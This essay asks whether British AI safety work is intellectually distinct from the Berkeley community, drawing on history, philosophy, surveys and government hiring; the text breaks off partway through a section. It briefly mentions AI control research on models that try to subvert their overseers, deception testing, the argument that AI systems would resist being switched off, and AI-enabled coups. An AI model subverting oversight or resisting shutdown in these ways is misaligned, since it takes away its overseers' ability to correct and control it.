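# Is British AI safety intellectually distinct from the Berkeley community?

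## The two communities and what would make them different

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many of the people who do this work live either around Berkeley and San Francisco in California or in the English cities of London, Oxford and Cambridge. People disagree about how much the two groups differ in their thinking. Some describe the British researchers as more philosophical, more academic and more concerned with government. Others see them as a branch of the Berkeley community, with the same funders, training programmes and employers.

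A 2026 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's debate takes place, assumes the first view is correct. *There should be more AI safety hubs* mainly argues for shared offices in cities such as Seattle and Denver. It warns that a movement concentrated in a few cities will fall into groupthink, and cites Britain as a sign that distance helps. According to the post, the British and Bay Area movements already have "distinct identities and priorities", which encourages debate that improves the work on both sides.

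The author gives no evidence for any of this, not even an example of a priority that one side holds and the other lacks, though perhaps nobody should expect that from a passing remark in an argument about office space. The remark also combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. The two groups might have different identities (a London researcher may well feel little kinship with Berkeley) but the same priorities. They might have different priorities but never argue about them, because each works on its own. And they might argue constantly without improving either side's work.

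### Who works where

In Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents before it switched to communications and policy in 2024. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, opened in 2016 and studies how machines could learn what people want. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, researches AI control, or ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. METR, which began in 2022 as ARC Evals, measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Most of this is technical AI safety, the part of the field that studies, tests and changes AI systems themselves. Berkeley also has a shared office, Constellation, and the research fellowship MATS began there.

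"Berkeley community" is a loose name, though, because its members are spread around the bay. San Francisco has Anthropic, OpenAI and another shared office, Mox. Mox's organisers wrote in a planning document that METR was thinking of moving to the city's financial district to be close to the large companies.

British AI safety started in Oxford. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history that draws on 323 dated events, takes the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as its earliest reference point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran this Oxford research centre from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, works on laws, institutions and policy for AI. Cambridge has the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of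 humanity's potential. London has Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), the shared office LISA, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models.

Head counts are harder to find. The same history lists 129 actors worldwide, from researchers to government bodies, but groups them by period, type and research direction rather than by country.

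### What it would take to have a separate culture

The dispute is over whether the two communities have different versions of what sociologists call an epistemic culture, a group's shared habits for deciding what counts as a good question, good evidence and a trustworthy source. The idea comes from Karin Knorr Cetina, who in 1999 compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and described how differently they establish facts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives examples of the norms that make up such a culture, which are standards for when to accept, share or challenge a claim. One is that other people must be able to replicate a finding, and another is that researchers must register a hypothesis before they test it. By this definition, a British taste for seminars or a Californian taste for living with one's colleagues is a difference in epistemic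 culture only if it changes which claims people believe or which questions they think are worth asking.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, how the project began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed kept meeting a tight-knit group at AI events that was well connected but outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that gave the group a lot of money, and Ahmed wanted to see what effect the money would have.

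So the team started from the Future Fund's grants, as Ahmed recalled on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, and from 80,000 Hours, a careers site belonging to effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or work. The study examines four sites, in the sense of places where the community makes and passes on its beliefs:

- Careers advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and a newcomer who picks up that scheme has also picked up a view about what a good question looks like.
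- AI forecasting, where people put dates and probabilities on future developments in AI.
- Research papers. People post a good deal of this work on forums without peer review, and others build on it very quickly.
- Prize competitions, in which a sponsor pays for the best answers to a question of the sponsor's choosing.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping circles had merged into one epistemic community, with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The circles came together around EA, longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority) and the study of existential risk. Navaie's summary of the study highlights the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Geography has little role in their account. The introduction follows an imaginary student at an American university who reads *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014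 book from Oxford, finds some forums, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. Ahmed did mention places on Overthink, describing a "Bay Area meets Oxbridge tie", with the two as core places "married in this movement".

The 2024 study probably could not have found a separate British culture even if there was one. The team chose its material by following connections through one donor's grants, one careers site and public forums, so it found people who already had something to do with each other. A Cambridge academic who published in philosophy journals, took no cryptocurrency money and never posted on LessWrong would hardly appear, yet the case for a separate British culture would rest on people like that. The team also compared AI safety with "AI ethics", the researchers and advocates who work on present-day harms such as biased hiring software, and in that comparison London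 and Berkeley are bound to look alike. Knorr Cetina could describe how physicists differ from biologists because she compared them directly, which the 2024 study did not do for London and Berkeley.

It does show that habits of thought have channels through which they can spread across borders. This is strong evidence against the British community being isolated, but weaker evidence against it being distinct, because groups in regular contact can keep their own standards. *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, by Kruse and Silvast, is about how separate academic and professional cultures collaborate and exchange knowledge (its "alignment" has nothing to do with AI).

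Ahmed has gone further elsewhere, using the British government's AI Safety Summit as the occasion to write of a "monoculture" in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023). A talk at the Science & Justice Research Center, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), added early findings from interviews with people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Interviews are better evidence here than forums because an interviewer can hear people disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and came away thinking the field was split on many important questions. Seventeen people are not a representative sample, but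 their disagreements are enough to make "monoculture" sound too strong. The interviews leave open whether any of these splits are between British and American researchers.

### Four ways to be an outpost

Sceptics usually call British AI safety an "outpost", which can mean at least four things. They may mean that its ideas come from elsewhere, that its money does, that organisations from elsewhere train and employ its people, or just that its beliefs and research topics are the same as Berkeley's. A group can be an outpost in one of these senses and quite independent in another.

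In the Overthink interview, Ahmed lists the books that became the community's canon, including *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Oxford philosophers wrote all three. If a group is an outpost of the place where its founding texts were written, Berkeley is arguably an intellectual outpost of Oxford.

Funding, however, can tie a British organisation to America. A London charity that lives on grants from Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, depends on American judgement for its budget, whatever its staff think. Some cases are mixed. UK AISI, a British government body, runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme that made 60 awards in its first round, but the programme's backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

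Training and employment influence researchers more slowly than funding does, but perhaps more deeply, because mentors teach beginners what a good project is. Someone who learned research in a programme from Berkeley and then joined the London office of a San Francisco company has been exposed to Californian standards in both places, and may have adopted them or grown tired of them. Their career alone doesn't show which, so one would have to look at their work.

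Shared belief differs from the other similarities because it is a possible result of them. Agreement between London and Berkeley suggests influence only where the evidence leaves room to disagree. Physicists in Geneva and Chicago agree about the electron because they have seen the same experiments, not because one group influenced the other. But the evidence does leave room to disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and it would be surprising for two groups to reach the same unusual answer to a question like that independently.

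### Four readings and what each predicts

If the British do have a distinct culture, place should matter even among people who do the same job. A London researcher and a Berkeley researcher who both study deception in language models would trust different evidence, and anybody who moved between the two cities would notice the change and adapt to it over some years. One obvious possibility is that the two communities take their standards from different places. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A British group that still took its standards from journals and university departments would be noticeably different.

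If Britain is an outpost of Berkeley, any differences between them should look like delays. New topics would appear in Berkeley and reach London some months later, and British organisations would change course when American funders or head offices did. Few ideas would move in the other direction. One British idea that changed what people in Berkeley work on would count against this view, and a steady supply of them would refute it.

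A third possibility is a single transatlantic network with local specialisms. Everybody shares roughly the same beliefs and standards, but policy people gather in London because the ministries are there, and engineers gather in the Bay Area because the companies are. Anyone who compares only averages could mistake this for a difference in culture. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of governance staff and 70% of technical staff in both places accept some claim about AI risk. If governance staff make up 60% of the British community and 20% of the Berkeley one, a survey would find that 46% of the British accept the claim, against 62% in Berkeley. Only a comparison of people in the same kind of job would show that the 16-point gap comes entirely from the mix of jobs.

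The divisions that matter may instead be between schools of thought, each with members in both countries. In that case a researcher's school should predict their views well, and also knowing their city should add almost nothing. An audit by Navaie, which scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several research habits, provides weak evidence for this. Two papers on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults, averaged 1.5 for institutionalised scepticism and 0 for transparency. Four papers on training models from human preferences averaged 0 for scepticism and 0.75 for transparency. Habits of evidence therefore seem to vary with the research topic. The evidence is weak because Navaie picked the papers for illustration and one person did most of the scoring.

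Each of these readings can be true of a different part of the field. For instance, governance might have a British culture while technical work does not.

Changes over time can also confound all of these comparisons. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field and finds that foundational and strategic work falls from 67% of activity in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. It warns that the counts partly reflect what was easy to collect, and the early figure rests on only nine events, but the direction of the change is hardly in doubt. Oxford was prominent when nearly everyone in AI safety was doing something like philosophy, so much of the large difference between Oxford in 2010 and Berkeley in 2026 may reflect how the whole field changed in between.

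## Oxford philosophy and the universities

People who call British AI safety philosophical usually have Oxford in mind, and Oxford philosophers did develop much of the argument for prioritizing the prevention of human extinction over almost every other good cause. The claim that British AI safety is more academic than Berkeley's is a separate one, about where people work and how they publish. It depends on Cambridge at least as much as on Oxford, and it is less well supported.

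### The argument for putting extinction first

The reasoning goes back to Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much bigger, because survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

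That assumes people who don't exist yet can count morally, and Parfit also found a puzzle there. If a government squanders its country's natural resources, over a century the policy changes who meets whom and who has children, so the people who suffer from it in 2150 would never have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that ethics needs a principle about how well future lives go, whoever lives them.

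Bostrom applied this kind of thinking to technology. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the final report on FHI by one of its longest-serving researchers, calls his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" foundational. The paper argues that a utilitarian should care more about whether humanity survives to settle other galaxies than about how soon it does. Each year of delay wastes a year of the vast number of lives that those galaxies' resources could support. But if the resources last at least a billion years, 1% of their value is worth at least ten million years of use. A utilitarian should therefore accept a ten-million-year delay in exchange for a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that humanity survives to use them.

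Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, all at Oxford, built longtermism partly on this foundation. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill argued that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Ough points out in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that their paper refers to "Astronomical Waste".

Suppose a donor can pay for a health programme that will certainly save 10,000 people, or for research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Assume a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The research then saves 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000,000 lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as the health programme. By this argument, even a sceptic who thinks the research is fifty times less effective than claimed should prefer it.

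The standard objection is that this arithmetic can justify almost anything. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a billion billion billion people in return. If you think there is a one in a hundred billion billion chance that this is true, handing over the wallet saves ten million lives in expectation, which is absurd. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and it suggests that something goes wrong when tiny probabilities are multiplied by enormous stakes.

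Defenders reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. In *The Precipice*, Ord put it at about one in ten over the next century. The *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that surveys AI researchers, reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. If the risk of extinction is 5% and a programme cuts it to 4.99%, the programme saves an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, not counting future people.

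This reply only half succeeds, because the same objection applies to individual contributions. A 5% risk may be large, but the difference one researcher or one grant makes to it could still be minute, and nobody can measure that difference. But the version with 800,000 lives matters for comparing Oxford with Berkeley, because it doesn't depend on Parfit or longtermism. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody now alive has reason enough to work on the problem. So even if Oxford's moral philosophy is sound and influential, a Berkeley engineer could have come to the same work without it.

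### How the ideas reached California

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Bostrom was an Oxford professor and Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer who never went to university, but they had known the same people since the 1990s. Both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts who hoped to radically improve human biology and lifespans. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the group's archived forum, also lists the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler as prominent members. Hanson later became a research associate of FHI, and Drexler joined its staff. Sandberg was also an Extropian.

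In November 2006 they gained a shared public venue, the group blog Overcoming Bias, which was about correcting errors in one's own thinking. Sandberg describes the blog as part of FHI's outreach. An early list of contributors, preserved in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, has 21 names, including Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Oxford lent the blog its name and some contributors, but two Americans, Hanson and Yudkowsky, wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. The page also records that none of the affiliated organisations paid for the posts. Hanson's main job was at George Mason University in Virginia.

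The most substantial argument there about AI was also between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In late 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could improve itself might overtake the rest of the world very suddenly, while Hanson argued that progress would spread across many firms and systems. MIRI, in Berkeley, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whose opening pages give Hanson's FHI title.

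Yudkowsky moved to a sister site, LessWrong, in early 2009 and took the old posts with him. The rationalist community, a movement concerned with sound reasoning and AI risk, grew up around the forum, which people now treat as the home of Berkeley's way of thinking. But the original site's About page described LessWrong as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University", adding that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorsed the views on it.

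Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The University of Oxford made the fullest claims for the book's influence in *AI*, a case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that helps decide how much public money each university gets. Oxford reported sales of over 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages. It also claimed that the book had reached more than seven million people, but that figure looks like the sum of 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on one site and 2.2 million on another, not a count of the book's readers.

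The evidence for Oxford's influence on philanthropy is better. Open Philanthropy, then based in San Francisco, recommended *Superintelligence* when it explained its decision to fund work on AI risk, and its chief executive named the book as one reason for taking the risk seriously. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to the area. Oxford had a strong incentive to exaggerate its influence, and Sandberg warns that the FHI report won't be "unbiased, nor complete". But Open Philanthropy's own published explanations support the claim that the book mattered, and it had no obvious reason to flatter Oxford.

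People made the journey too:

- Jan Leike spent a period at FHI, worked at Google DeepMind in London, then led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic. Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Miles Brundage was a research fellow at FHI from 2016 to 2018 and then worked on policy at OpenAI.
- Owain Evans, who at FHI helped build a test of whether language models give truthful answers, now runs Truthful AI in Berkeley.
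- Robert Long led FHI's programme on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or moral standing, and now runs Eleos AI, a Bay Area nonprofit with the same subject.

None of the four had trained in Oxford philosophy. Leike earned his doctorate in Australia, and the other three earned theirs at American universities. They all worked at FHI for a time before moving on, and Brundage went home to the United States when he joined OpenAI.

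Berkeley is partly an offshoot of Oxford in the moral case and the money that followed it, but the dates count against a stronger claim. In July 2000, five years before FHI existed, Yudkowsky and others founded the organisation that became MIRI. Several ideas also passed from California to Oxford. Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging on Overcoming Bias in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into an article in the journal *Analysis* two years later. The Californian researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". Sandberg similarly describes how FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". A 2015 paper on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, had three authors from MIRI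 and one from FHI.

Oxford's most distinctive contribution was an account of why the future matters so much. The account of how an AI might go wrong was joint work from the beginning, and Yudkowsky contributed at least as much to it as Bostrom did.

### FHI and the philosophy faculty

FHI closed on April 16, 2024. According to Sandberg, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Other people told Ough that FHI had been uncooperative about university rules, and a departing senior researcher complained that Bostrom neglected relations with Oxford. In 2023 the university also suspended Bostrom over a racist email from 1996, then cleared him after an investigation. Bostrom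 says the university denied any connection between the email and the closure. Asterisk, which published Ough's article, takes money from the philanthropy that was FHI's largest funder, but the article reports the complaints against FHI at length.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. One could conclude that FHI was always a group of Extropians with a prestigious affiliation rather than a real part of Oxford philosophy.

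Bostrom and Sandberg's premises about future people were respectable in Oxford ethics, and both men lodged in Parfit's house. The Global Priorities Institute, where Greaves worked on longtermism, was in the same faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and outlasted it. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less zany and "more academically legible". The faculty could evidently tolerate longtermist conclusions when they came as ordinary philosophy papers. Oxford also submitted FHI's work under Philosophy in the 2021 research assessment, only months after the hiring freeze began, so it was happy to count FHI as philosophy when that helped the university.

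FHI was typical of Oxford in its ethics, but its subjects, staff and attitude to journals were quite untypical of the university and resembled those of the Berkeley groups. FHI is poor evidence that the British are more academic, because Oxford's academics found the institute hard to work with.

### Who publishes in journals and who works at a university

Cambridge provides better evidence than Oxford that British AI safety is distinct. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Its philosophers, historians and computer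 scientists study present-day harms from AI as well as future ones. No Berkeley organisation is quite like it, although the University of California, Berkeley, was one of its founding partners.

Oxford still has an Institute for Ethics in AI, which grew out of a £150 million gift to the university in 2019. It works on topics such as democracy, human rights and medicine, most of which fall outside what people in the field call AI safety. Counting the institute makes British AI safety look more academic, but mainly by including people whom few would have in mind when comparing London with Berkeley.

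FHI began by publishing conventionally, producing 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg explains that money was short, and that researchers had to write work other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics, "just to pay the bills". When philanthropists offered money with fewer conditions, the pressure to publish in journals fell. FHI's early journal publishing therefore looks more like a response to funding than a British preference for peer review. In the 2010s, though, FHI researchers started presenting at AI conferences, partly to persuade sceptical engineers that AI safety was a real science.

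How a group publishes now depends on what kind of organisation it is, not which country it is in. Russell's centre at Berkeley sends papers to machine learning conferences because its doctoral students need conference publications. Redwood and METR put out reports, blog posts and preprints, and submit some of the work to conferences. Apollo Research in London does much the same. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is far too slow for work on the newest models.

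Transformer's article reports complaints about AI safety from academics, and North American academics make them at least as readily as British ones. The article describes a 2023 LessWrong post by the AI professor David Krueger, who had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Krueger warned that LessWrong's overconfidence put established academics off. Krueger was teaching at Cambridge at the time, which is the article's one hint of a difference between Britain and Berkeley, but is now at the University of Montreal. The article's other university critic, Naomi Saphra, who was at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the field to the way people feel about a stranger who wants to convert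 them.

University staff also lead a somewhat larger share of the British organisations than of the Berkeley ones. A university professor runs one of the four best-known Berkeley research groups (MIRI, Russell's centre, Redwood and METR). In Britain, university staff run two of six organisations. These are the two Cambridge centres, and the other four are Google DeepMind, Apollo, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford University in 2021. Adding Oxford's ethics institute makes it three of seven. With so few organisations, a single closure would change the result, and the count leaves out academics in other senior roles. AISI has had the Oxford professors Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield as research directors. Google DeepMind, however, chose a Berkeley professor, Anca Dragan, to lead its safety and alignment work.

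The claim that British AI safety is academic would have been much stronger around 2013, because FHI and the new Cambridge centre made up most of the British field outside DeepMind. People who make it now may be remembering that period accurately.

### What other academics worry about

Being in a university doesn't by itself make AI researchers worry about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them and alignment or control in 4.0%. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common.

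It is easy to read too much into this result. The question allowed only one main worry, so a researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction might still have chosen fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The sample is also weak. The team invited 99,516 people, and the final analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The survey closed in July 2024, and opinions may well have changed since.

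Katja Grace, who runs the surveys at AI Impacts, similarly criticizes the response rate. She also points out that the 5% median in the 2023 survey was the same among people who had barely thought about the subject. Many AI researchers seem to think a catastrophe is possible without making it their chief concern.

The two teams also disagree about what researchers' opinions are good for, which is a real difference in epistemic culture. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking scientists for probabilities because it treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace answers that every AI policy already relies on someone's guess, so it is better to ask well-informed people for theirs. This disagreement is between AI safety and an academic department that studies science from the outside, rather than between London and Berkeley. Oxford's FHI was on Berkeley's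 side, since Sandberg credits it with pioneering such surveys and FHI researchers co-wrote Grace's first.

The survey also allows a rare direct comparison by country. About 11% of respondents who named a country worked in Britain, and O'Donovan and colleagues found "no substantial divergences" between them and the rest on any major issue. The respondents were AI researchers in general, so the result can't rule out a difference between AI safety researchers in Britain and those elsewhere. But it makes it unlikely that British AI safety researchers get a distinct outlook from the British computer scientists around them.

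Academics outside the field may not know its arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 78% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. That could mean the arguments persuade people who hear them, or that people already worried go looking for them.

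### Philosophy in 2025 and 2026

The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025, the second Oxford University centre for longtermist philosophy to close in about a year. Much of the work continued at Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford whose staff include MacAskill, several former FHI researchers and the analyst Tom Davidson. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring about a century of technological change in a decade, and that governments should prepare for problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, examines one of those problems, which is that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse.

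MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays, from the same year, revise the older Oxford argument about extinction. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, but a surviving humanity would achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected loss from extinction is 20% × 10% = 2% of the best possible future. The expected loss from falling short after surviving is 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. The numbers are illustrative, and a critic can fairly ask how anyone would measure 10% of the best possible future. But if this philosophical argument from Oxford is even roughly right, a field that has concentrated on survival should devote much more of its effort to what comes afterwards.

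The Bay Area has philosophers too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies far more on argument and analogy than on experiments. Long's group at Eleos studies whether AI systems could be conscious. At Anthropic, the philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith helped write the document on values and character that the company published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. Both studied philosophy at Oxford.

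Askell and Carlsmith differ from MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought more in their jobs than in their ideas. The Forethought researchers write for governments, companies and other researchers, who may ignore them. Askell and Carlsmith have to decide what a particular model should do when, say, honesty and kindness conflict, and they can watch how it behaves afterwards. Philosophy makes up a larger share of British AI safety work, at least in Oxford, but the philosophers with the most direct influence on an AI system work in San Francisco.

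## Nearness to government and the weight of governance work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is on Parliament Square in London, close to the ministries it advises. Berkeley's researchers are more than 2,000 miles from the equivalent offices in Washington. People who call British AI safety more concerned with government sometimes mean that this nearness has changed how researchers in London think, and sometimes only that more of them work on governance. Counting jobs can test the second claim, but the first needs less direct evidence.

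### From officials' questions to researchers' standards

Nearness to Whitehall, the British central government and its civil service, could shape a research culture in stages, starting with the questions researchers study. Officials have to make decisions, often quickly, so they ask things that researchers might never ask themselves. Someone could study deception in language models for years, for example, without having to decide whether one should run a power station. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews British AI regulation and discusses what the country should do next, given that ministers want both economic growth from AI and less risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has advised ministers to name the parts of critical infrastructure where nobody should use autonomous AI agents. It also wanted them to explain why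 humans must control the power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

Some of the people who answer such questions then take government jobs. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was seconded to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Jade Leung, who helped build up the centre when it was part of FHI, led the governance team at OpenAI and then became AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A researcher in that position hears what ministers worry about and can tell former colleagues what kind of paper would help.

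The state is also now a large employer in the field. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Staff below its senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. For some posts the institute prefers people eligible for security clearance, which typically requires two years' residence in Britain, or about five for the most thorough check.

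Those rules favour people who settle in the country. People with clearance also see evidence they can't discuss on LessWrong, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. A group that relies on confidential findings has to trust institutions more than a group that argues in public. If government produces a different epistemic culture, this seems the most likely way.

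Managers may also start to judge research by its use to ministers. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job advert from early 2026, describes a team that will work out how people could lose control of AI agents and look for remedies "with a focus on measures the UK government are well-placed to implement". The team would presumably give less weight to a remedy that only Anthropic could carry out, however good it was. The institute changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, and later that year appointed an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Transformer saw the appointment as a sign that national security would remain the institute's focus.

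Each stage has therefore happened to at least one person. But none of these cases shows a researcher changing their mind about what counts as good evidence, and those who joined the government may already have liked policy. Following one person from a company into Whitehall would be more informative.

### A move from Google DeepMind to AISI

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes the job as "technical work motivated by policy", whose aims are to tell governments about the risks and possible remedies, and to help society coordinate on decisions that reduce risk.

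Irving thought that many safety methods would work given enough time, but that none was reliable yet and AI was advancing faster than they were. If the methods need time, somebody has to help governments and companies slow down or take more care, and very few senior technical researchers were working on that. He also disliked that safety work inside companies tends to speed up AI progress. He believed the benefits often outweighed this but remained uneasy about that argument.

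His account suggests that AISI and company safety teams judge results differently. A company's team succeeds when it makes a method work, while at AISI it can be just as valuable to show that a method doesn't work yet, because officials need to know what nobody can guarantee. Irving spends most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He also joined the British delegation to an AI summit in Seoul, which machine learning researchers don't normally do.

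Irving was trying to recruit people, so his praise for his colleagues and the lunch conversation should be discounted somewhat. But he had no obvious reason to invent other details, and these count against a separate British culture. When he asked what he would work on, since AISI already had people testing models, somebody answered "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. Evidently the government hadn't set his agenda. All but one of the many people he consulted about the move favoured AISI, and they seem to have seen it as another good place to do the same work.

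Irving brought his earlier ideas to AISI. One of its sketches of a safety case relies on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three were at OpenAI in San Francisco.

### Recruits and influence from California

Irving's route was common. According to a list of posts from UK AISI, its recruits in its first 11 weeks in 2023 included professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models to find their faults, came after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, another 2026 advert from the AI Security Institute, describes training at MATS as a useful signal in a candidate and lists METR and FAR, both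 in Berkeley, among possible collaborators.

In May 2024 the institute decided to open an office in San Francisco. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives the reasons as hiring, working with the American government's own institute, and engaging more with other researchers. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the decision "British leadership in AI in action", as Landi (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*. It could also be read as an admission that the people AISI needed were in California. The 2026 job adverts mention only British offices, so San Francisco doesn't seem to have become a second centre for hiring.

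The U.S. government recruited there too. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano as head of AI safety at the American institute and Rob Reich of Stanford as a senior adviser. Few people outside the AI companies and a handful of nonprofits had tested a large language model for dangerous abilities, so any government that wanted such tests would have hired from the same small pool.

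Besides a shortage of skills, critics suspected outside influence on the government's AI policy. In September 2023 Politico reported that funders and thinkers tied to Silicon Valley, many of them effective altruists, were shaping the AI plans of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. A month later, The Citizens published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation of the body that became AISI. It warned that the taskforce risked undue influence from private interests and that its members included adherents of effective altruism.

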